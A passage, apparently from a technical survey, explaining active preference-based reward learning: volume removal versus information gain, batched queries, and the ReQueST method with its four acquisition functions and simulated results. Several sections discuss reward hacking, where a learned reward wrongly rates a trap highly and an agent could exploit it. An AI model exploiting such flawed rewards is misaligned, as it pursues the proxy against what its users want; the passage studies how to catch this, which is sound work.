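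Two of the ten users differed from the rest. One preferred collisions to leaving the road. The other saw some of the collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. The distributions for these two users also stayed wider than the others'. A log of safe driving would not have contained the crashes that prompted these answers, and simulating them put nobody at risk. But simulated clips can be misread, as the second user's case shows. If a labeller sees a near miss where the simulator registers a collision, the system may treat an answer about near misses as an answer about collisions.

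The same users judged a robot that tossed a ball towards two baskets. Most had clear preferences after about 100 queries. The weights remained uncertain for one group because these users did not know how to compare trajectories in which the ball dropped between the baskets, even though the simulator showed these trajectories clearly.

### Two identical clips with the highest score

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) argued that volume removal tends to produce such difficulties. Their example is a robot that reaches for plates at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second and knows nothing about which speed its user prefers. If the robot asks the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. Lang and Baum had run into the same problem with bisection.

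An even more basic flaw of the volume-removal score is that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score. P(A | w) and P(B | w) add up to 1, so the two average losses do too, and the smaller one can never exceed 0.5. Any pair on which the average prediction is 0.5 therefore gets the maximum score. This includes identical trajectories, because their feature difference ψ is zero and every weight vector predicts each answer with probability 0.5.

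When a query shows the labeller two identical clips, either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, which removes half of the volume. The system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which returns them all to their previous values. The convergence guarantee does not rule out such queries, because it counts the volume removed before rescaling, so a plan that showed identical clips forever would still satisfy it.

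Bıyık and colleagues replace the score with information gain, which subtracts the labeller's own uncertainty about the answer from the system's. A question therefore scores highest when its answer is hard for the system to predict but easy for the labeller to give. The table compares the two scores for a system with two equally likely weight vectors.

| Chance of choosing A under the two weight vectors | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
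|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (identical clips) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.92 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 bits |

Volume removal gives the first four pairs the same score, although an answer about the first would reveal nothing about the weights and an answer about the fourth would almost settle which weights are right. It even ranks the last pair below two identical clips. Information gain ranks the identical clips lowest and takes no more computation, because both scores use the same predicted probabilities.

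An easy question can be uninformative. If both weight vectors gave A a probability of 0.99, the labeller would answer easily, but the system would learn nothing because it could already have predicted the answer.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser often stopping at local peaks, some of which are informative pairs, instead of reaching the global maximum, which would have been a worse query.

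The score also depends on the answer model. To speed up the sampling of weights, Bıyık and Sadigh approximated the probability of an answer by min(1, exp(w · ψ)) for A and min(1, exp(−w · ψ)) for B, which need not add up to 1. For identical clips both equal 1, so if the score used this approximation, either answer would remove nothing and the pair would score 0. The pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.44. The flaw therefore comes from combining volume removal with the logistic formula, and a different answer model can hide it.

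### Letting the labeller call it a tie, and knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also let labellers answer "about equal". They add a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. The chance of choosing A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))), swapping A and B gives the chance of choosing B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With δ at 1, the value in their experiments, a labeller calls two identical clips equal 46% of the time. If one clip's reward is higher by 2.2, this falls to 19%. With the extra answer, identical clips no longer get the highest volume-removal score. Labellers can also reply honestly when they cannot decide, as the "I don't know" answers of Angluin and colleagues allowed for membership queries.

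A further addition is a stopping rule. Each question has a penalty in the same units as information, and the system keeps asking only while the best available question is expected to yield more than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 bits and the best remaining question is expected to yield 0.08, the session ends. Looking further ahead would not change the decision, because with diminishing returns no later question can be worth more than the best one now.

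The cost can also reflect how hard a pair is to understand. In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a question a lower cost when its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, such as speed, and a higher cost when several features differed. The stopping rule achieved close to the best possible total of information minus cost in all four test environments.

### Fewer wrong answers

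Bıyık and colleagues created 100 simulated labellers with random weights in each of four environments: the driving simulator, the ball-tossing robot, an abstract mathematical system, and a simulated Fetch robot (a wheeled machine with an arm) that reached for a target among obstacles. In all four, learning the weights took fewer questions with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not labellers could answer "about equal".

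Part of information gain's advantage came from more accurate answers. In the driving task, the simulated labellers gave an average of 3.5 wrong answers to information-gain queries and 5.3 to volume-removal queries. When they could also answer "about equal", the averages fell to 1.7 and 2.2. The difference was greatest early on, when the system knows least and a wrong answer can mislead it most. Random queries caused only slightly more mistakes than information gain did, so the difference arose mainly because volume removal caused more mistakes than random queries.

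These simulated labellers made mistakes according to the same logistic formula that the system used to predict them. The simulations therefore show how much information gain helps when the formula is correct. Only tests with people can show whether the formula is accurate enough for real labellers.

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

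People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs they could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs, and this difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and said which suited them better. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. This test is the most convincing because it concerns behaviour and doesn't depend on the researchers' model of how people answer.

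Before the questions began, participants ranked the features in order of importance, a step Bıyık and colleagues included to encourage consistent answers. This may have made their answers fit the model unusually well, because someone who has just put safety above speed is likely to judge clips by those criteria, much as the linear reward assumes. People who haven't done the ranking might find the same questions harder. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method can recognise an easy question only as well as its model of the person allows. The logistic formula predicts hesitation only when two rewards are close, so it does not describe the mistake made by the user who took collisions for near misses.

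Later research on language models reached a compatible conclusion. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) argues that a good set of comparisons should cover varied examples and pair replies whose rewards differ moderately. If two replies are almost equally good, the person's choice is mostly noise, and if one is far better, the reward model can usually predict the choice.

### Three minutes of waiting for one question

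The labeller has to wait while the system solves an optimisation problem for each query. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per query for the driving task, 149 for tossing and 189 for a simulated swimming robot. At that speed, a labeller answering 150 driving queries would wait 3.3 hours in total, though each answer takes only a few seconds.

Bıyık and Sadigh's remedy is to prepare ten questions at a time. They start with the 200 highest-scoring pairs and thin them out, because the top ten tend to be near copies of one another, and the answer to the first would make the rest redundant. The best of their four methods, successive elimination, finds the two pairs most similar to each other, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

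The average time per driving query fell to 5.5 seconds, or about 14 minutes for 150 questions. A post by Stanford AI Lab reports a speed-up of 15 to 50 times across all the tasks. However, the system chooses the second to tenth questions in each batch without knowing the answer to the first, so it needs more questions in total. In the worst case covered by the guarantee, a batch of ten multiplies the number of questions by ten, because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. The increase was smaller in the experiments, and batches clearly beat random questions.

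The comparison of times is not entirely fair, as Bıyık and Sadigh point out. The slower method optimised the controls afresh for every question, while the batch method searched a set of 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated beforehand with random controls. They argue that the slower method would still have been inefficient with that set, since it has to resample the weights after every answer. But some of the speed-up comes from no longer constructing the questions.

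### Constructed questions or a very large pool

Choosing from 500,000 ready-made pairs is pool-based selection, although Bıyık and Sadigh describe their method as synthesising queries. The main experiments on information gain were also pool-based, using 500,000 queries made with uniformly random actions. Searching a fixed set of trajectories later became standard, and *APReL* provides this method.

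Because a simulator produced the pool, it can contain crashes that never happened to a real car, which a log cannot. But it contains an event only if random controls produced it. If a situation arises in 1 of every 10,000 random drives, the million trajectories in the pool will contain about 100 examples. If it requires a precise series of manoeuvres and arises once in 100 million drives, the pool will almost certainly contain none, though an optimiser that adjusts the controls could in principle produce it.

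Dropping the optimiser did little harm on these tasks and sometimes helped. Constructing each query with the optimiser gave the best results on an abstract test system where the controls were the features. In the tossing task and a game about landing a spacecraft, it did worse than the batch methods, even though those methods only searched a fixed pool. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser got stuck at poor local peaks. That fits the results, since small changes in control have complicated effects on where a ball or spacecraft ends up. Random sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't follow a gradient.

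The small number of features also favours a pool. However complicated the controls are, a query affects the driving weights only through the four numbers in ψ. If 500,000 pairs were spread evenly over four dimensions, they would give about 27 different values along each, which is fine enough to find a good question for most purposes. With 20 features, the same number of pairs would give fewer than two values along each.

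*APReL* also describes a way to construct trajectories without repeatedly adjusting them to raise the score. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) look for two weight vectors that are both plausible and very different from each other. A planner then finds the best trajectory for each, and the labeller compares the two. Each trajectory makes sense as an attempt to drive well by somebody's standards, which neither random controls nor volume removal guarantees. However, every question requires solving two planning problems. *APReL* avoids this by picking the two trajectories from its fixed set, although users can supply their own planner.

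### What the designer supplies in advance

A reward with four weights needs few answers because the designer has already chosen the features, leaving only their weights to be learned. Once the system has learned how a person weighs speed against distance, it can score any trajectory in any traffic. But the reward ignores anything the features leave out. If no feature measures how sharply the car brakes, two trajectories that differ only in braking have the same predicted reward. Even if the labeller consistently prefers the gentler one, the system will treat those answers as random noise. Volume removal and information gain cannot uncover the omission because both compare only weight vectors for the chosen features.

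Stanford AI Lab calls the linear assumption mild because the features could come from a neural network. The designer would then not have to choose them by hand, but the network would have to learn features that matter to people, and those would be only as reliable as its training data. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper, replaces the weighted sum with a flexible function fitted directly to the comparisons. For language models, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Shen and colleagues, applies classical methods of experimental design to the last layer of a neural reward model. That layer is also a weighted sum, so much of the mathematics still applies.

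The simulator shows what any controls would lead to, without risk, and its predictions are correct by definition because the car exists only inside it. Predictions about a physical robot have no such guarantee. Stanford AI Lab warns that a system cannot simply try arbitrary controls on a machine that could cause harm, and Bıyık and Sadigh leave the problem of keeping unsafe inputs out of the optimisation to further research. Reddy and colleagues, who count this work among the closest predecessors of ReQueST, had to use a simulator learned from data to construct their questions.

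## ReQueST: how the questions are built

ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, constructs its questions inside this learned simulator. The name stands for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

The agent starts with no information about how its environment works, what its user wants or which states are unsafe. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of reaching an unsafe state, driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss.

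### From unlabelled data to a planning agent

ReQueST begins with data that needs no labeller, such as random actions, safe demonstrations by an expert or records of past failures. It trains two models on this data. A generative model gives each possible starting state s₀ a probability, and a dynamics model gives a probability to each possible next state after an action. Multiplied together, these probabilities show how plausible a whole trajectory τ is:

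p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Random exploration can run into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues accept this because the same two models can serve any number of later tasks, so the exploration doesn't have to be repeated for each one. That argument holds when the unsafe state is a toy car on grass, but where even one accident is unacceptable, the designer has to rely on demonstrations and existing records.

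The labeller then joins a loop:

1. The system constructs four trajectories, one for each of its four acquisition functions.
2. The labeller marks every transition in them (a state, an action and the state that follows) as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The system adds the answers to its training data and retrains an ensemble of four neural networks.
4. The loop repeats until the labeller is satisfied with the reward model.

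The training data starts with a small set of labelled demonstrations, which need not show good behaviour. In one test environment, the video game Car Racing, a car should cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass. Each constructed trajectory there has 50 transitions, so one round of the loop takes 200 labels. In a simpler navigation task, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal and avoid a trap. Each trajectory there has one transition, so a round takes four labels.

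The networks predict the labels, and the system turns the average of their predictions into a reward with three fixed numbers:

R̂ = p(good) × R_good + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe + p(neutral) × R_neutral.

In the navigation task, a good transition is worth 1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. In Car Racing the values are 10, −1 and 0. Suppose the networks on average give a transition a 0.6 chance of being good, 0.1 of being unsafe and 0.3 of being neutral. Its reward is −0.4 in the navigation task and 5.9 in Car Racing, so the first agent would avoid it and the second would seek it out. Reddy and colleagues chose the values so that the navigating agent would keep well clear of the trap and the car would not drive too timidly. The designer therefore decides how heavily to penalise the states that the labeller calls unsafe. Three categories are easy to apply, but they treat a scratched bumper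 and a serious crash the same.

The constructed trajectories also help the labeller decide when to stop, because they show which behaviour the reward model currently rates highest and lowest and where its predictions are least certain. According to Reddy and colleagues, who consider this safer than releasing the agent and watching for trouble, the labeller can stop once the high and low ratings look right and the uncertain cases are hard for a person too.

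An agent acts in the environment only after this. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could train it, but Reddy and colleagues use model-predictive control, which reuses the dynamics model. At every step, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, carries out the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. It looks 50 steps ahead in Car Racing and 500 in the navigation task. Leike and Reddy explain that a planner can avoid an unsafe state by predicting it, whereas methods that learn by trial and error can't. However, the planner depends on the same dynamics model that produced the questions. If that model wrongly predicts that the car will grip the road in a fast bend, the labeller never sees the skid and the planner doesn't account for it.

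### Usefulness plus realism

To construct a query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that solves

maximise over τ: J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J, one of the four acquisition functions, measures how useful labels for the trajectory would be. The term log p(τ) penalizes implausible trajectories, since it becomes more negative as the two models give the trajectory a lower probability. The realism weight λ sets how heavily this penalty counts against usefulness.

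Suppose trajectory A has a usefulness of 0.30 and a log probability of −12, while trajectory B has 0.10 and −5. With λ at 0.01, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.05, so the system shows A to the labeller. With λ at 0.1, A scores −0.90 and B scores −0.40, so it shows B. With λ at 0, plausibility doesn't affect the score.

The formula for p(τ) has no term for how likely the actions are. It therefore does not penalize a trajectory in which the car swerves onto the grass for no reason, as long as the images that follow are what swerving would produce. This matters a great deal for safety questions, because the system can show behaviour that no sensible driver would choose while keeping the car's motion realistic.

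The search uses Adam, a gradient method common in training neural networks, to repeatedly adjust the trajectory to raise the total score. If the simulator does not provide gradients, a gradient-free search method can replace Adam.

### Where the reward models disagree

The first acquisition function looks for trajectories on which the four networks make different predictions. Labels there are likely to change the reward model. For each transition, the system compares the prediction pᵢ of each network with the average prediction p̄, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

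J_u(τ) = average over transitions of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c) / q(c)).

Here m is the number of networks, and the sum in the KL formula runs over the three labels c.

Take two networks and one transition. The first network gives the labels good, neutral and unsafe the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the second gives them (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). For the first network, the divergence is

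0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) = 0.46 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.31.

The second network gives the same result by symmetry, so the score is 0.31 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

Now suppose both networks predict (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The average is the same as before, but neither network differs from it, so the score is 0. Both networks treat the first two labels as equally likely, and an answer would not show that either network was wrong. The score therefore favors cases the models have not yet learned over cases that are inherently ambiguous.

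This is the same quantity as the information gain that Bıyık and colleagues used for driving, with the networks in place of the candidate reward functions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) shows that the average divergence equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. In the example, that is 0.95 − 0.64, or 0.31 again. Reddy and colleagues mention mutual information, another name for information gain, in a footnote as an alternative they did not compare, but *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) confirms that the two measures are identical for an ensemble of this kind. ReQueST therefore avoids the flaw of volume removal, which gave two identical clips the highest possible score.

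In practice, ignorance and ambiguity are harder to separate. Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits, and the images with the highest disagreement looked coherent but ambiguous. This is probably because each network places the border between two digits slightly differently and makes confident predictions on both sides of it. Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that modern neural networks are typically overconfident. Four overconfident networks will then make conflicting predictions about a shape that a person would call unclear.

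The score also rates each transition separately and averages the results, so in a long trajectory 50 nearly identical uncertain moments count as much as 50 different ones, even though labeling the first few would resolve most of the uncertainty in the rest. In Car Racing, the query with the highest uncertainty shows the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, as one would expect from a score that rewards staying in uncertain states.

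The more serious weakness is that all four networks can agree on a wrong answer. Reddy and colleagues train every network on all the data and vary only the random seed. The classical way to make networks differ is to give each one a different sample of the data, but Fredsgaard and Schmidt report that this often harms deep networks, because each one has less to learn from. When only the seed varies, the disagreement reflects only the random starting points of training, according to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, adds that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with its training inputs. If a cliff edge resembles ordinary floor, all four networks could confidently rate it "good", and the disagreement score would be almost 0.

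### The highest and the lowest predicted reward

The second acquisition function can catch that mistake, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. It adds up the predicted rewards,

J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(transition),

and the system constructs the trajectory with the largest total. The labeller sees what the reward model rates as excellent behaviour. If some of it is bad, the "unsafe" and "neutral" labels correct the model. The error in question is a false positive, which an agent could otherwise exploit through reward hacking.

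In Christiano and colleagues' training loop, the labeller saw behaviour that exploited the reward model only after the agent had started using it. ReQueST searches for highly rated behaviour in the learned simulator before any agent acts on the reward model. When the reward model is sound, the resulting queries show ordinary behaviour. In Car Racing, for example, a fully trained model produced a car that drove down the road and took a turn. Labelling these queries adds little to the training data, but the queries show the labeller that the highest-rated behaviour is acceptable.

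The search can fail to find a trick for two reasons. Adam may stop at a local maximum, as the quasi-Newton optimiser did in the tossing task, and a planner with a different starting point might reach a higher one. The trick may also depend on physics that the dynamics model gets wrong, so it cannot appear in the simulator.

The third acquisition function is the same sum with its sign reversed:

J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ).

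One acquisition function produces the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward. In Car Racing, the car leaves the road as quickly as possible. Reddy and colleagues include this function because it helps in practice to balance the training data, by supplying unsafe examples that a reward-seeking agent rarely produces. They do not regard it as a substitute for the value of information.

These queries also test whether the model correctly identifies danger. Suppose the networks have learned from a few crashes that everything near a wall is unsafe. The lowest-rated trajectory might then show a robot moving safely along a corridor, which the labeller would mark as neutral. That label corrects a false alarm that would otherwise make the agent needlessly cautious. The queries do not directly reveal dangers the model has overlooked, because it does not predict low rewards for them.

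### Unfamiliar states

An unsafe state that all four networks confidently classify as neutral escapes every score so far. The networks don't disagree about it, and its predicted reward is neither especially high nor especially low. The fourth acquisition function can still lead to it, because it ignores the predictions and looks for states unlike those already labelled:

J_n(τ) = average over labelled trajectories τ′ of d(τ, τ′), where d(τ, τ′) = average over pairs of states of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖).

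The function f compresses a state into a short list of numbers, and ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ is the straight-line distance between two of these lists. Two identical states contribute −1. The contribution rises to −0.37 at a distance of 1 and −0.05 at a distance of 3, and beyond that it is close to 0. Moving away from a cluster of labelled states therefore raises the score a lot at first, then hardly at all.

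Reddy and colleagues call novelty a naive substitute for the value of information. It is most useful early on, when the networks have seen too few labels for their disagreement to be informative and their reward predictions are still crude. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it directly compares a candidate with the training inputs. But an unfamiliar state may not be important. In Car Racing, the most novel trajectory showed the car standing still, since the labelled data mostly showed it moving. With the realism weight at 0, the car instead headed for the edge of the map, where the game displays only a white void.

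ReQueST builds a separate trajectory for each function. Reddy and colleagues point out that a designer could also add functions together. For instance, the sum of J₊ and J_n would favour behaviour that has high predicted reward and is unlike anything the labeller has judged.

### What the substitutes lose

Reddy and colleagues could not optimise the value of information directly. They do not assume that the agent's deployment environment is known during training, so they cannot measure how much the agent would improve there. Even with a copy of that environment, the calculation would be infeasible. A Car Racing query has 50 transitions with three possible labels each, which gives 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) possible sets of answers, and the system would have to go through them again after every small adjustment to the trajectory.

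A question can reduce uncertainty about rewards without helping the agent decide what to do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. There are four items on a grid, and the robot can take only four steps. It doesn't know the person's tastes but can ask for a rating of any item. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. The robot needs to ask about only those two items to choose a route, but a method designed to reduce uncertainty everywhere would have it ask about all four.

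Ensemble disagreement also doesn't account for how much the networks' predicted rewards differ. In the worked example, one network predicted a good transition and the other a neutral one. Under the navigation task's reward values, their predicted rewards are −0.2 and −0.9. If the second network had assigned its 0.8 probability to "unsafe" instead, its predicted reward would be −7.9, and the gap between the two predictions would be 11 times as large. The disagreement score would still be 0.31, so the system would be no more likely to ask about the transition.

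Lindner and colleagues propose a measure tied more closely to the choice of policy (a rule for choosing actions). Their system draws several reward functions that fit the answers so far and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain and asks the question that would reduce this uncertainty most. The researchers don't try to learn which policy is best, partly because that would require a probability for every possible policy, and partly because it matters little which of two almost equally good policies the agent follows.

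Their approach assumes that the agent can interact freely with its environment, an assumption ReQueST cannot make. A learned dynamics model could replace real interaction, but the system would still need information about where the agent will start and what it will encounter. If the robot moves to another kitchen where the pear is within reach, the rating that looked like a waste of time becomes necessary. Broad coverage is therefore a reasonable precaution for an agent bound for an unknown place. Even there, J₊ retains some connection to the agent's decisions, since a planner will steer towards whatever the reward model rates highest.

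### Keeping the questions legible

Optimising any of the four functions without restraint can produce images that mean nothing to a person. ReQueST limits this partly by searching in a compressed space. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, in which an encoder reduces each image to a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values and is reduced to eight numbers, while a frame of Car Racing is reduced to 32 numbers. The optimiser adjusts the code, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

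Most combinations of 784 brightness values look like static, but most codes in the region the decoder learned from produce something with the strokes of a digit. The uncertain digits in ReQueST were therefore ambiguous but coherent, whereas Lang and Baum's labellers had faced blurs. Even with compression, the digits that maximised novelty looked grainy and clustered around a few of the ten shapes.

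The realism weight, λ, sets the size of the penalty on unlikely codes. Training the autoencoder gives the codes a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so for digits the penalty grows with the squared distance from zero. The paper's appendix prints this term without its minus sign, apparently by mistake. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the uncertainty queries and 0.01 for the novelty queries. A single value would hardly suit all the functions, because their scales differ. With three labels, the disagreement score cannot exceed 1.1, while the summed reward of a 50-step drive in Car Racing can reach 500.

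A high λ pulls the queries away from the rare situations that motivated them. The generative model learns what is likely from recorded data, so it gives rare events a low probability even when they are possible. Changing λ also cannot make the generator produce situations missing from its training data. In the digit experiment, the agent's training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, so Reddy and colleagues trained the generator on all ten digits to let it produce the missing ones.

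The system can synthesize a trajectory in two ways. In collocation, it treats every state as a free variable and relies on λ to keep successive states consistent. The car may then jump across the track between two frames if the gain in usefulness outweighs the penalty. In shooting, the system chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model computes everything that follows. Reddy and colleagues write shooting as λ = ∞ because no gain can outweigh the penalty for departing from the predicted motion.

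Queries in the navigation task used λ = 0, so they did not have to follow the environment's dynamics. Each was a single transition from the agent's usual starting point to any position the optimiser selected. A real agent moves at most 0.01 per step and would need at least 142 steps to cross the square diagonally, but a query can cross it in one. This caused no trouble because the labeller was a program that used only the final position. A person who saw a robot vanish and reappear inside a trap might not know what to judge.

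### Two repairs for Car Racing

In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that the basic objective produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high, so they changed the search in two ways.

Each query now began with a real state from the recorded data instead of an optimised one, so at least the first image was genuine.

They also began optimising the later states indirectly, through the dynamics model. In Car Racing, this model predicts five possible outcomes for each step, with a probability for each, because an image of the track doesn't show everything that determines the next one. The optimiser now chose the actions and the weights used to blend these outcomes, and the blend became the next state. This limited it to blends of outcomes the model had predicted, though it could still favour unlikely ones. The realism term became a cross-entropy penalty on giving weight to unlikely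 outcomes. With three outcomes of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0.51 for putting all the weight on the first and 2.30 for putting it all on the last, each multiplied by λ.

Reddy and colleagues report that this form was easier to optimise and gave more comprehensible queries. For their standard Car Racing setting they used λ = ∞, so the optimiser chose only the actions. This produced the clips described above, in which the car takes a bend, leaves the road, slows at its edge or stands still. At λ = 0 most of the behaviour was similar but less realistic, and the optimiser maximised each acquisition function more aggressively.

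The repairs narrow the range of possible queries. With free states, a query could start in any situation the generative model could represent. In the repaired version, everything the labeller sees must be reachable within 50 steps of a recorded state. A query can still show a car driving off the road, since grass is always nearby, but it could not show a collision with a second car if the recordings contained only one.

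## ReQueST in simulation: what the questions taught

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three simulated tasks, with a simulated labeller that never misread a clip or made mistakes from fatigue. The results therefore show how much can be learned from the questions when the answers are reliable.

### Three tasks with a gap between training and use

The experiments mainly tested whether a reward model would still work in situations the agent had not met in its training environment. The simplest task uses handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and only 0 to 4 in the test. Each image is independent of the others, so the task tests the choice of questions without involving planning.

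In the navigation task, as Leike and Reddy explain, the agent starts in the lower left corner of the square, at (0, 0), during training and in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), in the test. The goal is towards the lower left and the trap is towards the upper right, so the agent reaches the goal in training without going near the trap but starts the test close to the trap. The third task, Car Racing, tests whether the method also works when each state is an image.

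Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines adapted from earlier research. Both use questions about behaviour recorded in the training environment. In one, the behaviour consists of random trajectories. In the other, it comes from an agent that tries to maximise the current reward model, much as in the training loop of Christiano and colleagues.

The experiments used only three random seeds. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second one time in 20 by chance. The main differences are too large for this to be a serious worry, but it is a reason to be cautious about small ones.

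### Twice the performance, and no crashes

In the test environments, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. In navigation, its reward model detected all the unsafe states, and the agent learned to avoid the trap completely. Agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time.

In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's crash rate in the navigation test fell from 0.9 to almost 0 as the number of queries grew, while the baselines' stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. Its success rate settled between about 0.6 and 0.8, and the baselines' remained at 0. So in about 20% to 40% of its attempts, the ReQueST agent neither crashed nor reached the goal. A reward model that classified every position as unsafe would also recognise all the unsafe states, but its agent would have no reason to head for the goal. ReQueST's success rate rules out a model that extreme, but its model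 may still have classified some safe positions as unsafe.

A crash rate of zero is also only as reliable as the number of episodes it was measured over. An agent that crashes in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash. That level of certainty is good enough for a toy agent in a square, but it would not be for a car.

In Car Racing, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The car earns 10 for each new patch of road and loses 1 for each step on the grass, so a car that covers 170 patches without leaving the road scores the same 1,700 as one that covers 180 patches and spends 100 steps on the grass. ReQueST therefore produced a better driver by the game's standard, but the total reward doesn't show how much of the improvement was in safety. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via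 World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Car Racing experiment that reports the share of steps on the grass or kerb separately from the total reward.

### A false reward beyond the goal

The navigation task also gives the clearest example of a constructed question that corrects reward hacking. Early in training, the reward model has labels for positions around the starting corner and the goal. The goal is up and to the right of that corner, so moving in that direction from the corner is good. The model wrongly extrapolates that continuing in the same direction past the goal is also good.

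A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let x be the agent's position along the diagonal, from 0 at the training start to 1 at the opposite corner. Suppose the labeller has marked x = 0.2 as neutral and x = 0.3 as good, and that the model fits a logistic curve to these answers:

p(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(x − 0.25))).

This gives 0.27 at the neutral point and 0.73 at the good one, which is a reasonable fit. At x = 0.9 it gives more than 0.999. With a reward of 1 for a good transition, the predicted reward is therefore higher at x = 0.9 than at the goal. If the trap is at x = 0.9, the true reward there is −10.

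A reward-maximising query finds this mistake immediately, because the predicted reward is highest in the far corner. The labeller marks that position as neutral or unsafe, and the model lowers its prediction there. The model may still overrate the stretch between the goal and the corner, in which case the next reward-maximising query moves there and the labeller corrects that too. By the time the search returns to the goal, the false reward has been removed without any agent having acted on it.

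Each of these queries is a possible counterexample. In Angluin's method, the oracle had to find counterexamples itself. Here the optimiser proposes them, and the labeller only has to judge one position for each. This is much easier for a person, but it catches only the mistakes that raise the predicted reward.

The baselines had no comparable way to find the error. Leike and Reddy explain that agents in the training environment find the goal immediately and then don't explore further. The labels therefore never contradict the false extrapolation, and the learned reward map shows no trap. In the test, the agent starts in the corner where the model's predicted reward is too high.

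The correction was possible only because the navigation queries could ignore the real agent's movement limit of 0.01 per step. Under that limit, even a 50-step trajectory from the training start would have covered at most 0.5, about a third of the diagonal, so the labeller would not have seen the far corner.

### What each kind of query contributed

ReQueST has two advantages over the baselines. It can draw on a generative model that covers more than the training environment, and it optimises its queries. To separate their effects, Reddy and colleagues also tried using random samples from the generative model as queries. The optimised queries made better use of the labels than the random ones.

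The navigation task shows why this is expected. Suppose the trap is a circle of radius 0.1 in a unit square. It covers about 3% of the area, so about 1 in 32 random queries lands in it. To learn where the edge is, the model needs labels close to it, but only about 1 in 80 random queries falls within 0.01 of the edge. Once the reward models have found the trap, they disagree most along its edge, so the uncertainty queries go directly there.

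In an ablation, Reddy and colleagues varied which of the four acquisition functions supplied the queries. Uncertainty queries mattered most in navigation, which fits a task whose whole difficulty is locating the boundaries of two regions. In Car Racing, reward-minimising queries contributed most, which supports including them as a source of unsafe examples. Leike and Reddy add that each function's usefulness also depends on how much data the system has already collected.

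The novelty queries became repetitive, possibly because the formula averages a candidate's distance from all the labelled trajectories. Suppose the labeller has judged 100 trajectories, and a candidate is so far from all of them that its novelty score is about 0, the maximum. If the system proposed the same candidate again after the labeller had judged it, the score would fall only to about −0.01, because the one identical trajectory would be averaged with 100 distant ones. A score based on the nearest labelled trajectory would fall to −1 and push the search elsewhere.

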